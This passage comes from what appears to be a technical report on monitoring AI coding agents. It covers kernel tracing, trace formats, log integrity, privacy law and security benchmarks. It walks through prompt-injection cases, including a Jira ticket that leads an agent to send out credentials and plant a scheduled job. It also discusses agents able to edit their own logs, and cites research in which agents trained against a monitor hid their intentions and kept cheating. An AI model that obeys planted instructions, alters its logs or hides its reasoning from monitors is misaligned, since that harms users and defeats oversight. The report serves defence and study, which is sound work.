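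AgentSight then uses three clues to match actions to model responses. The first is ancestry, meaning that the agent, or a process it started, carried out the action. The second is timing, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response. The third is matching details, such as a filename that appears in both the response and a request to the kernel. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

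In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a software project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions that presented stealing a system file as a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which traced the attack from the web page to the outgoing transfer. The second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. The test used a single staged attack, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would detect attacks.

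Three coding tasks took only 0.4% to 4.9% longer with AgentSight running. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *AgentLoupe* with a newer version of Claude Code and similar tasks, and found slowdowns of 1.7% to 4.5%. These figures are not very precise, because each average came from only three runs in the first study and five in the second. In one of the second study's comparisons, a task finished slightly faster with a monitor than without one.

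A more serious limitation concerns delayed effects. Bao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to create a scheduled job. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler runs the job, which connects to the attacker's server. AgentSight cannot link this connection to the agent's earlier action, because the agent did not start the process and the time window closed long before.

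AgentLoupe addresses this by labelling files and network connections as well as processes. When a process in an agent session writes a file, the file gets the session's label, and any process that later opens the file inherits it. In Bao and colleagues' test, the label linked the scheduled connection to the original request. In another test, it linked a session that planted an instruction in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, to a later session that obeyed the instruction.

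Following labels raised the slowdown to between 4.5% and 8%. Labels can also spread too far, because every program that reads a file an agent once edited may be linked to the agent. Bao and colleagues limit this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but they have not measured how often the links are wrong or missing.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels without capturing prompts, and reports a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%. Its main aim, like that of Bao and colleagues, is to follow effects that pass through a file to a process the agent did not start. It also warns of scripts that finish within milliseconds and never appear in the agent's log. Kernel tracing produces more data to store and sort than the other methods. Sysdig's figure of about seven processes for each logged action gives a rough idea of how much more.

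All three research systems were built for Linux, so they would suit Uber's Linux development machines but not its MacBooks. On Macs, companies depend on the process, file and network events that EDR already collects.

### The Jira attack at each collection point

The differences are easier to see in a single session. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to summarise a Jira ticket that contains hidden instructions. The agent fetches the ticket from a remote MCP server, opens a file of cloud credentials with its built-in file tool, and runs a command that sends the contents to an outside server. The command also creates a scheduled job that repeats the transfer after the session ends.

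| | Local log | Gateway | Hooks | Kernel tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's prompt | Yes | Model gateway only | Yes, on submission | Only with captured model traffic |
| Text of the ticket | Yes, as a tool result | Yes | Yes, after the call | Only with captured model traffic |
| Agent's reasoning | If the product saves it | Model gateway, if readable | Varies by product | Only with captured model traffic, if readable |
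| Opening the credentials file | Yes, as a tool call | Model gateway only | Yes, before and after | Yes, as a file event |
| Sending the contents out | The command and its output | The command, at a model gateway | The command and its output | The process and the connection |
| Scheduled job an hour later | No | No | No | Yes, but only AgentLoupe's method links it to the session |
| Delay before the company has the record | Up to an hour | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
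| Main cost | Keeping parsers up to date | Routing all traffic through a shared server | A script or web request for every event | 0.2–8% slower tasks in tests, and much more data |
| Common way to fail | The format changes or someone alters the file | The agent connects by another route | Someone disables the hook, or the product has none | The tracer links events wrongly or not at all |

An MCP gateway would record only an ordinary request for a ticket. The local log and the hooks both contain enough to raise suspicion, because they show a prompt for a summary followed by a tool call that opens a credentials file. For coding agents, it makes sense to start with local logs, which are inexpensive and cover past activity, then add hooks on the products that support them. Full kernel tracing is harder to justify on every laptop while the published tests consist of a few staged attacks. A company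 that already has EDR can get part of the benefit by matching its events to agent sessions.

### Protecting the record

Local logs are weaker evidence when the agent they record can change them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores its transcripts as plain text in the user's home folder. The agent normally runs with that user's permissions, so it can edit or delete the transcripts unless a sandbox or another control prevents it. Malware running under the same account could do so too. This can also happen by accident, since an agent that deletes too much during a cleanup may remove its own history.

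General-purpose agents have a similar design problem. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four, including OpenClaw, and found that in all of them the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code therefore has a good chance of getting past the checks. Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, but the same weakness affects any log that the monitored program can write to.

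The simplest defence against tampering is to send records from the laptop to a server quickly. An hourly upload can leave a record only on the laptop for up to an hour, while a hook that forwards each event reduces this to moments. If the server uses append-only storage, where the employee's account can add records but not change them, later tampering on the laptop does not affect the copies already sent.

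Hash chains add a further check by including in each record a short fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old record breaks every link that follows. Someone who controls the whole file could recalculate the chain from the altered record onward, so the latest fingerprint needs to go to a separate system regularly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends this combination and notes that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the American standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

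These measures protect existing records, but they do not help if the agent program never wrote an entry or wrote a false one. To catch those failures, a company needs a second source that the agent does not control. Sysdig's chief technology officer, Loris Degioanni, told Help Net Security that an agent's own account is useful context but not evidence, and that a mismatch between the account and the agent's actions is itself a detection. Sysdig sells a product that makes this comparison, but the argument is sound.

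There are about seven processes for every logged action, so the two records never match line by line, and an alert on every unlogged process would be useless. It is more useful to look for larger gaps, such as an agent that ran for forty minutes without leaving a transcript, or a connection to an unfamiliar server during a session whose log shows no network activity. In a related approach, SentinelOne's product joins agent events and endpoint events in one graph, so an analyst can trace a process back to the user's request.

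The second source has limits too. Cui and colleagues assume the attacker has not gained control of the kernel, an assumption that is less safe on laptops where developers have administrator rights. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of the field, concludes that existing systems offer only limited tracing that can withstand a deliberate attack.

### How far to trust recorded reasoning

Even an unaltered log may give an incomplete account of why the agent acted, because sometimes the company never receives the full reasoning in readable form. Codex, for example, leaves only a readable summary. Recording at a model gateway or with a kernel tracer that removes the connection's encryption does not help, because the full reasoning is encrypted separately. The public ADR Sensor's sample record has no separate field for reasoning either, only the agent's visible messages and tool calls.

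Even fully readable reasoning can leave out what influenced a model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These percentages probably don't carry over to current agents, because both models are long out of date and a quiz question needs less written planning than a long coding task. But the result still shows that something can influence a model without appearing in its reasoning, and hidden text in a ticket could influence an agent in the same way.

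Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used a model to monitor an AI agent for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor was far better at detecting cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs. But when the researchers trained the agent to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, the agent learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating. How much a security team can learn from an agent's reasoning therefore depends partly on how the vendor trained the model, which the team usually cannot check.

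The incidents of July 2026 also showed the value of recording agents' reasoning. It revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had doubted its authority and that Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was inside a real system, neither of which could have been established from a list of processes and connections.

Incriminating reasoning is therefore strong grounds for an investigation, but innocent reasoning should count for much less, because an agent that has accepted an attacker's story may repeat it in good faith. In AgentSight's test, the hidden page presented the theft as part of the build, and an agent that believed this could truthfully write that it was building the project. Reviewers do better to start from the user's prompt and ask whether the task required the agent's actions. Building a software project does not require sending the system's list of user accounts to a stranger's server.

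## Trace formats, privacy and retention

An agent's log records the user's prompt, a request to run a tool, and the tool's output as separate entries, and the output may come many lines after the request. To reconstruct the session, a program has to work out which entries belong together and in what order. The ADR Sensor does this after the event, producing records in which a session ID groups the entries, a sequence number orders the messages, and each tool result is nested inside the call that produced it.

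Matching each tool result to its call is easy if the agent gives every call an ID. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* shows an example in which a model's request for the weather in Paris and the answer carry the same ID. Without IDs, a parser has to rely on the order of the entries, and it can match results to the wrong calls when an agent runs several tools at once. For example, it might attach the contents of a credentials file to a call that opened a harmless file.

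The alternative is to record the links while the agent is running, which is called tracing.

### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record their activity and send those records elsewhere. It is well established in conventional software. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports that the project has reached the foundation's highest maturity level, with more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies.

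A trace is the linked record of one task, and a span is one timed step within it. Each span carries its trace's ID, its own ID and the ID of its parent, which is the span that started it. The first span has no parent. Viewing software uses the parent IDs to draw the spans as a tree.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the steps standard names. An `invoke_agent` span covers the agent's work on a request, a `chat` span covers one call to the model, and an `execute_tool` span covers one run of a tool. Suppose a developer asks for a summary of a Jira ticket, and the agent fetches the ticket and then opens a local file. The trace might look like this:

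```
invoke_agent coding-assistant     INTERNAL
├── chat example-model            CLIENT    model requests the ticket
├── tools/call get_ticket         CLIENT    agent calls the Jira server
│   └── tools/call get_ticket     SERVER    Jira server handles the call
├── chat example-model            CLIENT    model requests a file
├── execute_tool read_file        INTERNAL  agent opens the file
└── chat example-model            CLIENT    model writes the answer
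```

The words in capitals show where the work happened. A CLIENT span times a request to another program, a SERVER span times that program's handling of the request, and an INTERNAL span times work inside the agent's own program. The MCP call has two spans because two programs timed it. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), software that traces MCP should add the MCP details to any existing `execute_tool` span so that the same call doesn't appear twice.

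A trace often covers less than a session. In Cloudflare's *Tracing*, the documentation for the company's agent tools, each user request and its response form one trace, so a long conversation produces many. An attack can span several traces, for example if an agent reads a poisoned ticket during the first request and acts on it during the fourth. To see the whole attack, an investigator has to collect every trace with the same conversation ID. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires that ID only when it is available, so a company should check that its agents supply it.

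### Carrying the identifier across the protocol

The Jira server can only place its span under the agent's if it knows which trace the request belongs to. Passing this information along with a request is called context propagation. In MCP, the agent's program puts it in a field named `_meta`, next to the tool's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives this example of the value, which has the key `traceparent`:

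`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two characters are the format version, the next 32 are the trace ID, and the 16 after that are the ID of the span that made the request. The last two are flags, which here indicate that the client is recording the trace. The server copies the trace ID into its own span and names the client's span as the parent. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that the method also works for servers that run on the same computer and don't use HTTP, because the value travels inside the message and not in an HTTP header.

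Without propagation, the agent's program and the server record separate traces, with nothing to connect them. Suppose a company discovers hidden instructions in a ticket and wants to find every agent that read it. The server recorded 400 fetches of the ticket. Matching those fetches to sessions by time would be unreliable on a busy server, and the request numbers wouldn't help, because they can be simple numbers like 2 that many clients will use. A shared trace ID links each fetch to the agent's own trace, which shows what the agent did next.

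Trace IDs became more important in July 2026, when a new version of MCP removed sessions so that any copy of a server can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Previously, a remote server could issue a session ID that the client had to repeat with every request, so the server's operator could at least group the calls from one connection. Clients should now identify themselves with each request, but the example in the rules gives only the application's name and version, which could be the same for thousands of employees. The release also standardized the names of the trace keys, deprecated MCP's own logging feature, and recommended OpenTelemetry for structured records.

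The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification now sets the names of the fields that carry trace context. Before it did, one developer might have written `traceparent` and another `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. The proposal that standardized the names warns that such a difference would break traces. Support still depends on the software version. According to Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, version 2 of the official Python package for MCP passes trace context automatically, while servers built on version 1 need patches to the package's private code. A company with many internal MCP servers will probably have some that break traces.

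Propagation also has limits that an upgrade won't remove. An outside company that runs an MCP server can receive the trace ID but doesn't have to share its spans. The ID doesn't prove who sent it, and a compromised client could omit it or copy one from another session. A server that holds sensitive data should therefore also record the authenticated account. MCP also allows a `baggage` key, which carries extra labels the developer chooses. A customer's name placed there could reach every server on the path, including those run by outsiders.

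### AgentEvent compared with OpenTelemetry

The ADR Sensor produces session records in a common format called AgentEvent, rather than traces. The table matches the fields in Uber's sample record to their nearest equivalents in OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI.

| Information | AgentEvent | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Record | `uuid` | Trace ID and span ID |
| Session | `session_id` | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, when available |
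| Computer and user | `hostname`, `username` | None in these conventions |
| Agent product | `source` | `gen_ai.agent.name`, when available |
| Model | `model` | Model requested and model that answered |
| Project folder | `project_path` | None in these conventions |
| Time | One `timestamp` for the session | Start and end of every step |
| Order of events | `sequence_id` on each message | Times and parent spans |
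| Conversation | `chat_history` | `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages`, off by default |
| Tool | `tool_name`, `tool_type` | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.type` |
| Tool input and output | `arguments`, `result` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, off by default |
| Success or failure | `status` | Span status and `error.type` |
| Tokens used | None | Input, output and cached tokens |

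AgentEvent suits investigation because it identifies the user and the computer and includes the conversation. OpenTelemetry's format suits debugging because it shows which step was slow, which one failed and how many tokens each model call used. A developer can often fix a slow tool without reading users' prompts.

Each format lacks something the other's users would want. The sample AgentEvent has no timestamps for individual messages or tool calls, so if endpoint software recorded a suspicious connection at 14:03:20, an analyst couldn't tell from the AgentEvent alone which tool call was running. It also has no parent IDs, which would make it harder to follow work that one agent handed to another. OpenTelemetry's general conventions can describe computers and users, but the company has to make sure its agents add those fields. Converting between the formats works well only if the missing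 information is still available somewhere. Storing the trace ID in the AgentEvent would be a simple improvement, because an analyst could then go from the session to the timings and the server's record of each call.

Operations teams often sample traces, keeping only a fraction of them, because they take up a lot of space. A fault that slows every hundredth request will still show up in a sample, but a single attack probably won't. OpenTelemetry asks programs to supply details such as the model and the server's address at the start of a `chat` span, so that sampling software can use them to decide what to keep. Those details don't reveal whether the agent is about to open a credentials file. Security teams therefore need either an unsampled copy or a system that chooses which traces to keep after they are complete.

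### The conventions are still in development

OpenTelemetry is mature, but its generative AI conventions are not. In May 2026, Greptime found them still marked "Development", so names and structures may change, and found no public timetable for a stable version. In June the project moved them to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). They were still in Development on 4 December, when *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) advised developers to pin the versions they use.

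Changes to field names can break security rules without anyone noticing. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a rule that searched for the old field would stop finding anything. It also replaced separate events for each message with combined lists of messages. Tracing software written for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old format until someone switches it over, so a company may receive both formats at once.

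A field with a stable name can still have different meanings across providers. Holloran notes that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes those read from a cache, while Anthropic's excludes them. If a program copies both counts into the same field without adjusting them, a rule that flags runaway agents by token use could miss a heavily cached Claude session.

Adding traces to an agent framework also requires finding where a recorder can attach, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, and keeping up with later changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents do much of this work and engineers review the result. Model companies are starting to help too. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic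 added trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. This mainly helps companies that build their own agents on that platform.

The conventions are usable now, particularly for tracing calls between agents and internal servers. But a security team shouldn't let its only record depend on field names that may change. It can translate incoming traces into its own format and run a daily test session, with an alert if any expected field is missing.

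### What to do with prompts and results

The example trace above would look the same whether `read_file` opened the project's README or a file of cloud passwords. The file's path is in the tool's arguments, the hidden instruction is in the ticket's text, and the user's request is in the prompt. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave all three out by default. Detection depends heavily on this content, as later sections show.

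The same content also includes the data a company most needs to protect. When an agent opens a credentials file, the tool result contains the credentials, so recording it creates another copy of them. Prompts can include customers' details, unreleased plans or an employee's question about a medical leave form. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than its database. An attacker who got into the trace store might find more working passwords there than on any single laptop.

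OpenTelemetry offers three ways to handle the content.

By default, the trace leaves out message content and shows the steps, times and errors. This is often enough for operations work. For security, the trace can show that an agent ran an unusual tool or an unusual number of tools, but rarely why.

Messages can be recorded directly on the span, where anyone with access to the trace can read them. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where volumes are manageable and the storage meets any applicable privacy rules, for example before a product goes live. Long conversations can exceed the storage system's size limits, so tracing software may truncate messages. An attacker could then place malicious instructions far enough into a long document that the trace leaves them out.

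For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content outside the trace and putting a reference to it on the span. Developers can then see the trace while only the security team can open the content, and each store can have its own retention period. The program that uploads the content can remove secrets first, and it should run even for traces that sampling discards.

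The third method suits security teams best but takes the most work. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's documentation still listed a common way to record the references as a to-do item, so companies had to invent their own. They also have to coordinate the deletion of content and spans. If the content is deleted after 30 days and the spans are kept for a year, most of the references will point to content that no longer exists, which may be acceptable if investigators know about it. During an incident, someone needs to be able to suspend deletion for the sessions involved.

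Defaults also vary between products. Cloudflare documents two agent frameworks, Think and Flue, that produce the same standard spans. Think stores messages and tool data only if a developer turns this on, while Flue stores messages, standing instructions, tool arguments and results unless a developer turns this off. A company that used both without checking would have too little evidence from Think and perhaps too much personal data from Flue. The settings are also easy to get wrong. Greptime and Holloran give different names for the environment variable that controls content capture, and a program will normally ignore a variable it doesn't recognise. The only reliable check is to run a session containing a known phrase and search for it afterwards.

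### Uber's choices

ADR needs the content, so Uber collects it and restricts what happens to it afterwards. Li and colleagues describe four main measures:

- Automated scanning removes secrets and tokens from stored telemetry where possible.
- Uber keeps the telemetry for 13 months, for security purposes.
- Only security staff have access, and each person gets no more than their job requires.
- Legal, privacy and risk management teams reviewed the system before Uber deployed it.

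Redaction is harder for ADR than for most systems because its most common finding is exposed credentials. Analysts need to know that a password leaked, which system it opens and whether it appeared elsewhere, but not the password itself. One solution is to replace each secret with its type and a keyed fingerprint, a short code calculated from the secret and a separately stored key. Copies of the same password then produce the same code, and nobody can test guesses against it without the key. Li and colleagues don't say whether Uber does this.

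Scanners used for redaction can easily miss a password mentioned in an ordinary sentence, and names, addresses and medical details are even harder to detect. Redaction in the central store also doesn't affect the agent's transcript on the laptop or the copy already sent to the model provider.

Thirteen months is much longer than the 30 days Claude Code normally keeps its transcripts. The extra time helps when a company learns of an attack late. If it discovers in November that a skill has been stealing data since February, it can look up every session that used the skill. But it also has to store a very large collection of sensitive conversations. At 50,000 sessions a day, the lower of Uber's 2026 figures, 13 months of records would cover about 20 million sessions. Li and colleagues don't explain why they chose this period, and a company copying it should have its own reasons. As a reasonable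 compromise, a company could delete the full content of unflagged sessions after a few months and keep a smaller record, such as the tools, skills and servers used, for longer. It could then still identify the sessions affected by the malicious skill, though not everything that happened in them.

Restricting access to security staff is sensible, but telemetry may also go to an outside model provider. ADR's detector passes sessions to a language model, and the published tests used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that uses an outside model this way needs a contract that covers how long the provider keeps the data and whether it may train on it.

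### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Apart from specific rules for remote biometric identification, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain, and it has no general requirement to save every prompt in full.

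An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to be high-risk under the Act. The high-risk category mainly covers AI in regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The logging rules could therefore apply to a recruitment agent but not to a coding agent built on the same model. Annex III also includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that detects attacks in agent sessions has a different purpose, but it could become high-risk if a company began using it to rate its programmers.

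The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that plans to rely on the later dates should confirm them in the Act's current consolidated text.

For most companies with coding agents, data protection law matters more, and it already applies. Agent sessions linked to a named employee are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so the employer needs a legal basis for collecting them. Consent rarely works, because employees can't easily refuse their employer, so companies usually rely on their legitimate interest in security. They must then show that the monitoring is necessary and that employees' rights don't outweigh that interest.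 They also have to tell staff what they collect and why, collect no more than the purpose requires, and delete the data when they no longer need it. Systematic monitoring of staff will often require a formal impact assessment beforehand. The GDPR sets no maximum retention period, so 13 months could be lawful at one company and excessive at another.

Human rights law also limits how employers monitor messages. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer fired him after reading private messages he had sent from a work account. The national courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. An employer that reads agent prompts should expect the same questions, even if its rules forbid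 personal use.

National employment law can add further conditions. In Germany, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement before installing a tool like the ADR Sensor, because the council has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. American law is generally more permissive, but New York State requires private employers that monitor email, internet or telephone use to notify new employees in writing. A multinational company may therefore need different settings in different countries, such as capturing all content in one and only the content of flagged sessions in another.

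## Security benchmarks and automated attack testing

Security teams use benchmarks to test in advance how well a company's agents and detectors would cope with an attack. A benchmark is a set of prepared tasks with known right answers. Session records help the company investigate an attack, but they don't provide this advance test.

People often confuse two kinds of agent security benchmark. One measures how well an agent resists attacks, using the attack success rate. The other measures how well a detector recognises bad sessions, using precision and recall. If researchers plant malicious instructions in 100 sessions and the agent follows them in 10, the attack success rate is 10%. A detector that flags 8 of those 10 sessions has a recall of 80%. Switching to a more resistant model might cut the attack success rate to 1% without improving the detector.

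Researchers use some benchmarks to test both agents and attack detectors, so the two kinds of results are easy to confuse. AgentDojo's designers built it to test agents and their defences, but Li and colleagues at Uber used 93 of its tasks to test ADR as a detector. ADR's 100% recall on those tasks doesn't show how often the attacks would fool an agent.

The two kinds of test can also differ on what counts as a bad session. Suppose an agent reads a ticket containing hidden malicious instructions, ignores them and finishes its job. ATBench, a detector benchmark described below, treats such a session as safe because the attack failed. An analyst would still want an alert, because the ticket is still there and the next agent may obey it. A detector that raised this alert would score lower on ATBench.

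### How an AgentDojo task works

Debenedetti and others published AgentDojo in 2024. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. In one banking example, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called bill-december-2023.txt. The test runs in four steps:

1. AgentDojo sets up a simulated bank account and puts the attacker's instructions in text the agent will have to read, such as the bill.
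2. The agent opens the bill with a tool, so the instructions enter its prompt.
3. The agent keeps calling tools, which change the simulated account, until it considers the job done.
4. A program inspects the result. It checks whether the agent paid the bill and, separately, whether it did what the attacker wanted, such as sending money to another account.

The last step of a test scores the attack's outcome rather than the agent's intentions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can make the attacker's tool call and still pass because the call lacked data it needed to work. According to *AgentXploit* (2026), AgentDojo has four suites (banking, Slack, travel and office work) with 629 combinations of user and attacker tasks.

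*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the three rates that researchers usually report: the attack success rate; clean utility, which is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack; and utility under attack, which is the same share when there is one. The utility figures matter because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. In *Kairos* (2026), adding a prompt-injection detector to an agent running GPT-4.1 cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 9.5%, but clean utility fell from 82.7% to 40.1%.

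### Newer models and AgentDojo

For GPT-4.1, an old model, the attack success rate without a defence ranged from 21.4% in the travel suite to 88.6% in Slack. Newer models do much better. *GRAD* (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash without a defence, and only 1 of 70 attacks succeeded, although every injection reached the agent. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two models from 2026 resisted all the banking attacks across 20 task pairs each. Ma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), frontier models have saturated fixed benchmarks of this kind since autumn 2025.

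Some of these samples are small. If none of 20 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. But the results are all consistent, and AgentDojo's standard attack can no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

Models are still vulnerable to attack. *Bounded Agents* cites results from the Gray Swan arena, where people compete to attack agents. Across 272,000 attempts, attacks succeeded at least occasionally against all 13 frontier models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attacker who can easily send many messages doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that ignores one message will probably ignore a near-copy, but a determined attacker will vary the message.

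Low attack success rates can also make weak defences look strong. If only 0.3% of attacks succeed against the bare model, a vendor can report a rate near zero even if its defence does nothing. A company comparing products should therefore also ask for the attack success rate without the defence.

### Tests built for MCP

AgentDojo is older than the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and puts its attacks in tool output. MCP servers give attackers other methods, and *MCPTox* (2025) tests one of them, tool poisoning, which puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. The agent reads descriptions before it calls any tool, so the attack can work even if the agent never uses the poisoned one. Attacks written for tool output succeeded much less often when the researchers moved them into descriptions, so a test that reused those attacks would make agents look safer than they are.

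*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) is broader, covering 12 types of attack, including tools with confusingly similar names, false error messages and tool responses that impersonate the user. It tested ten agents on 2,000 attack instances using 405 real tools, some harmless and some malicious. More capable models were more vulnerable because they were better at calling tools and following instructions. The recent trend on AgentDojo is the opposite, possibly because model companies have trained heavily against instructions in tool output and less against the other attacks. The MSB test dates from October 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

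MSB also introduced a score that combines security with usefulness. *Kairos* uses a version that multiplies clean utility by the share of attacks that fail. The prompt-injection detector lowered the GPT-4.1 agent's combined score from 43.8% to 36.3%. A bank might still reasonably prefer the agent with the detector, since one fraudulent payment can cost more than many failed tasks. The combined score is convenient for ranking products, but it hides this trade-off between security and usefulness.

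*MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tests models on real MCP servers in five areas, including web search and code repositories, with 20 types of attack. Some of its tasks require several steps across more than one server. All the models tested were vulnerable, and there was a trade-off between safety and completing the task. *MCPSecBench* (2025) compares applications as well as models. Some core weaknesses affected Claude, OpenAI and Cursor, while whether other attacks succeeded depended on the application. A company that uses the same model in two applications should therefore test both.

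Small details of a benchmark can distort its results. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) changed the names of tools without changing the attacks. Attack success rates shifted widely on MCPTox and Agent Security Bench but barely moved on AgentDojo, where one renaming made a difference of 0.88 percentage points. If renaming tools can shift a model's MCPTox score widely, a modest gap between two models on that benchmark is not good evidence that one is safer.

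### ATBench and TraceSafe

Benchmarks for detectors give the detector a written record of a session and compare its verdict with a label, so they don't need a live agent.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of agent interactions, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. The records average nine turns and together use 1,954 different tools. All the records are synthetic. A planning program picks a risk and some tools, and language models then write the user's request, the tool calls, the results and the agent's replies. The program also makes safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so a developer who splits these pairs at random between training and test data will get an inflated score. In some records, the risk appears early but takes effect only several turns later.

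The labels come from the plan for each record. Automatic checks then remove implausible records, and human reviewers audit the rest. The audit changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe labels but made 165 corrections to the finer labels, which record where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. People also find these distinctions hard; in a separate study, human annotators agreed on how the agent had failed only 67.3% of the time.

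GPT-5.4 had the best result in the original tests, with an F1 score of 76.7%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On ATBench, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 68.5% and a recall of 87.1%. It caught about 433 of the 497 unsafe sessions but also flagged about 199 of the 503 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 40%. Its F1 score overstates its performance, because a detector that flagged every session would have an F1 of 66.4%, only about ten points lower.

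GPT-5.4 was also much worse at explaining what had gone wrong, identifying the source of the risk in only 33.6% of the unsafe sessions. An analyst who gets an alert with the wrong source may waste time reading the user's prompts when the problem was a tool.

Later ATBench results are hard to compare. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured GPT-5.4 at 69.8%, seven points lower than the original paper did, and its own small guard model at 71.2%. Different prompts or settings probably explain the gap between the two GPT-5.4 scores, so a lead of one or two points between papers means little. *DriftNet* (September 2026) still cited 76.7% as the best score by a frontier model. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and the leading models of December may well score higher.

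The benchmark version matters even more. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.2 at 90.7% on an earlier set of 500 records, but the model scored 71.8% on the full 1,000. On the earlier set, their guard model scored below two versions of *AgentDoG* (2026), a guard from the Shanghai laboratory that also helped build ATBench. Feng and colleagues attribute most of that lead to AgentDoG's training on records in ATBench's format. StepGuard comes from the same laboratory, and its training data follow ATBench's method of choosing tools and risks. A company whose logs look different from ATBench's shouldn't expect the same results.

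In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took another approach to labelling. They started with sessions in which agents had completed a task correctly, then used a program to change one step. For example, it might insert an instruction into a tool's description, or make the agent pass a password to a weather tool that doesn't need it. The label is reliable because the researchers know what they changed and where. Each record stops at the altered step, so the test shows whether a guard could intervene in time. Tests on completed sessions can't show this, and *PASTABench* (2026) makes the same objection to guards that judge only completed sessions.

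TraceSafe covers 12 types of fault, with 90 records for each, plus unaltered sessions. Only two types are prompt injection and three are leaks of private data. The other seven are faults such as an invented argument, an outdated tool or a missing data type, which would rarely interest a security team.

The 20 guards scored poorly on TraceSafe. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe records a guard flags and the share of harmless records it does not flag, so a guard that flags everything scores 50%. When guards only had to classify records as safe or unsafe, the best score was 62.8%. It came from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which flagged 68.9% of the unsafe records and 43% of the harmless ones. In one version of the test, the small model Qwen3-1.7B flagged every harmless record.

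The wording of the question had a large effect on scores. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B scored about 48% when asked to answer safe or unsafe, but 83.6% when asked to choose from a few broad categories of risk. A missing data type is a fault, but most people wouldn't call it unsafe, so some of the errors on the safe-or-unsafe question may be disagreements about what "unsafe" means. Performance also correlated strongly with skill at handling structured data such as JSON (0.79), and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. A guard that is good at blocking offensive chat may therefore be a poor choice for reading tool calls.

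### What ADR-Bench contains

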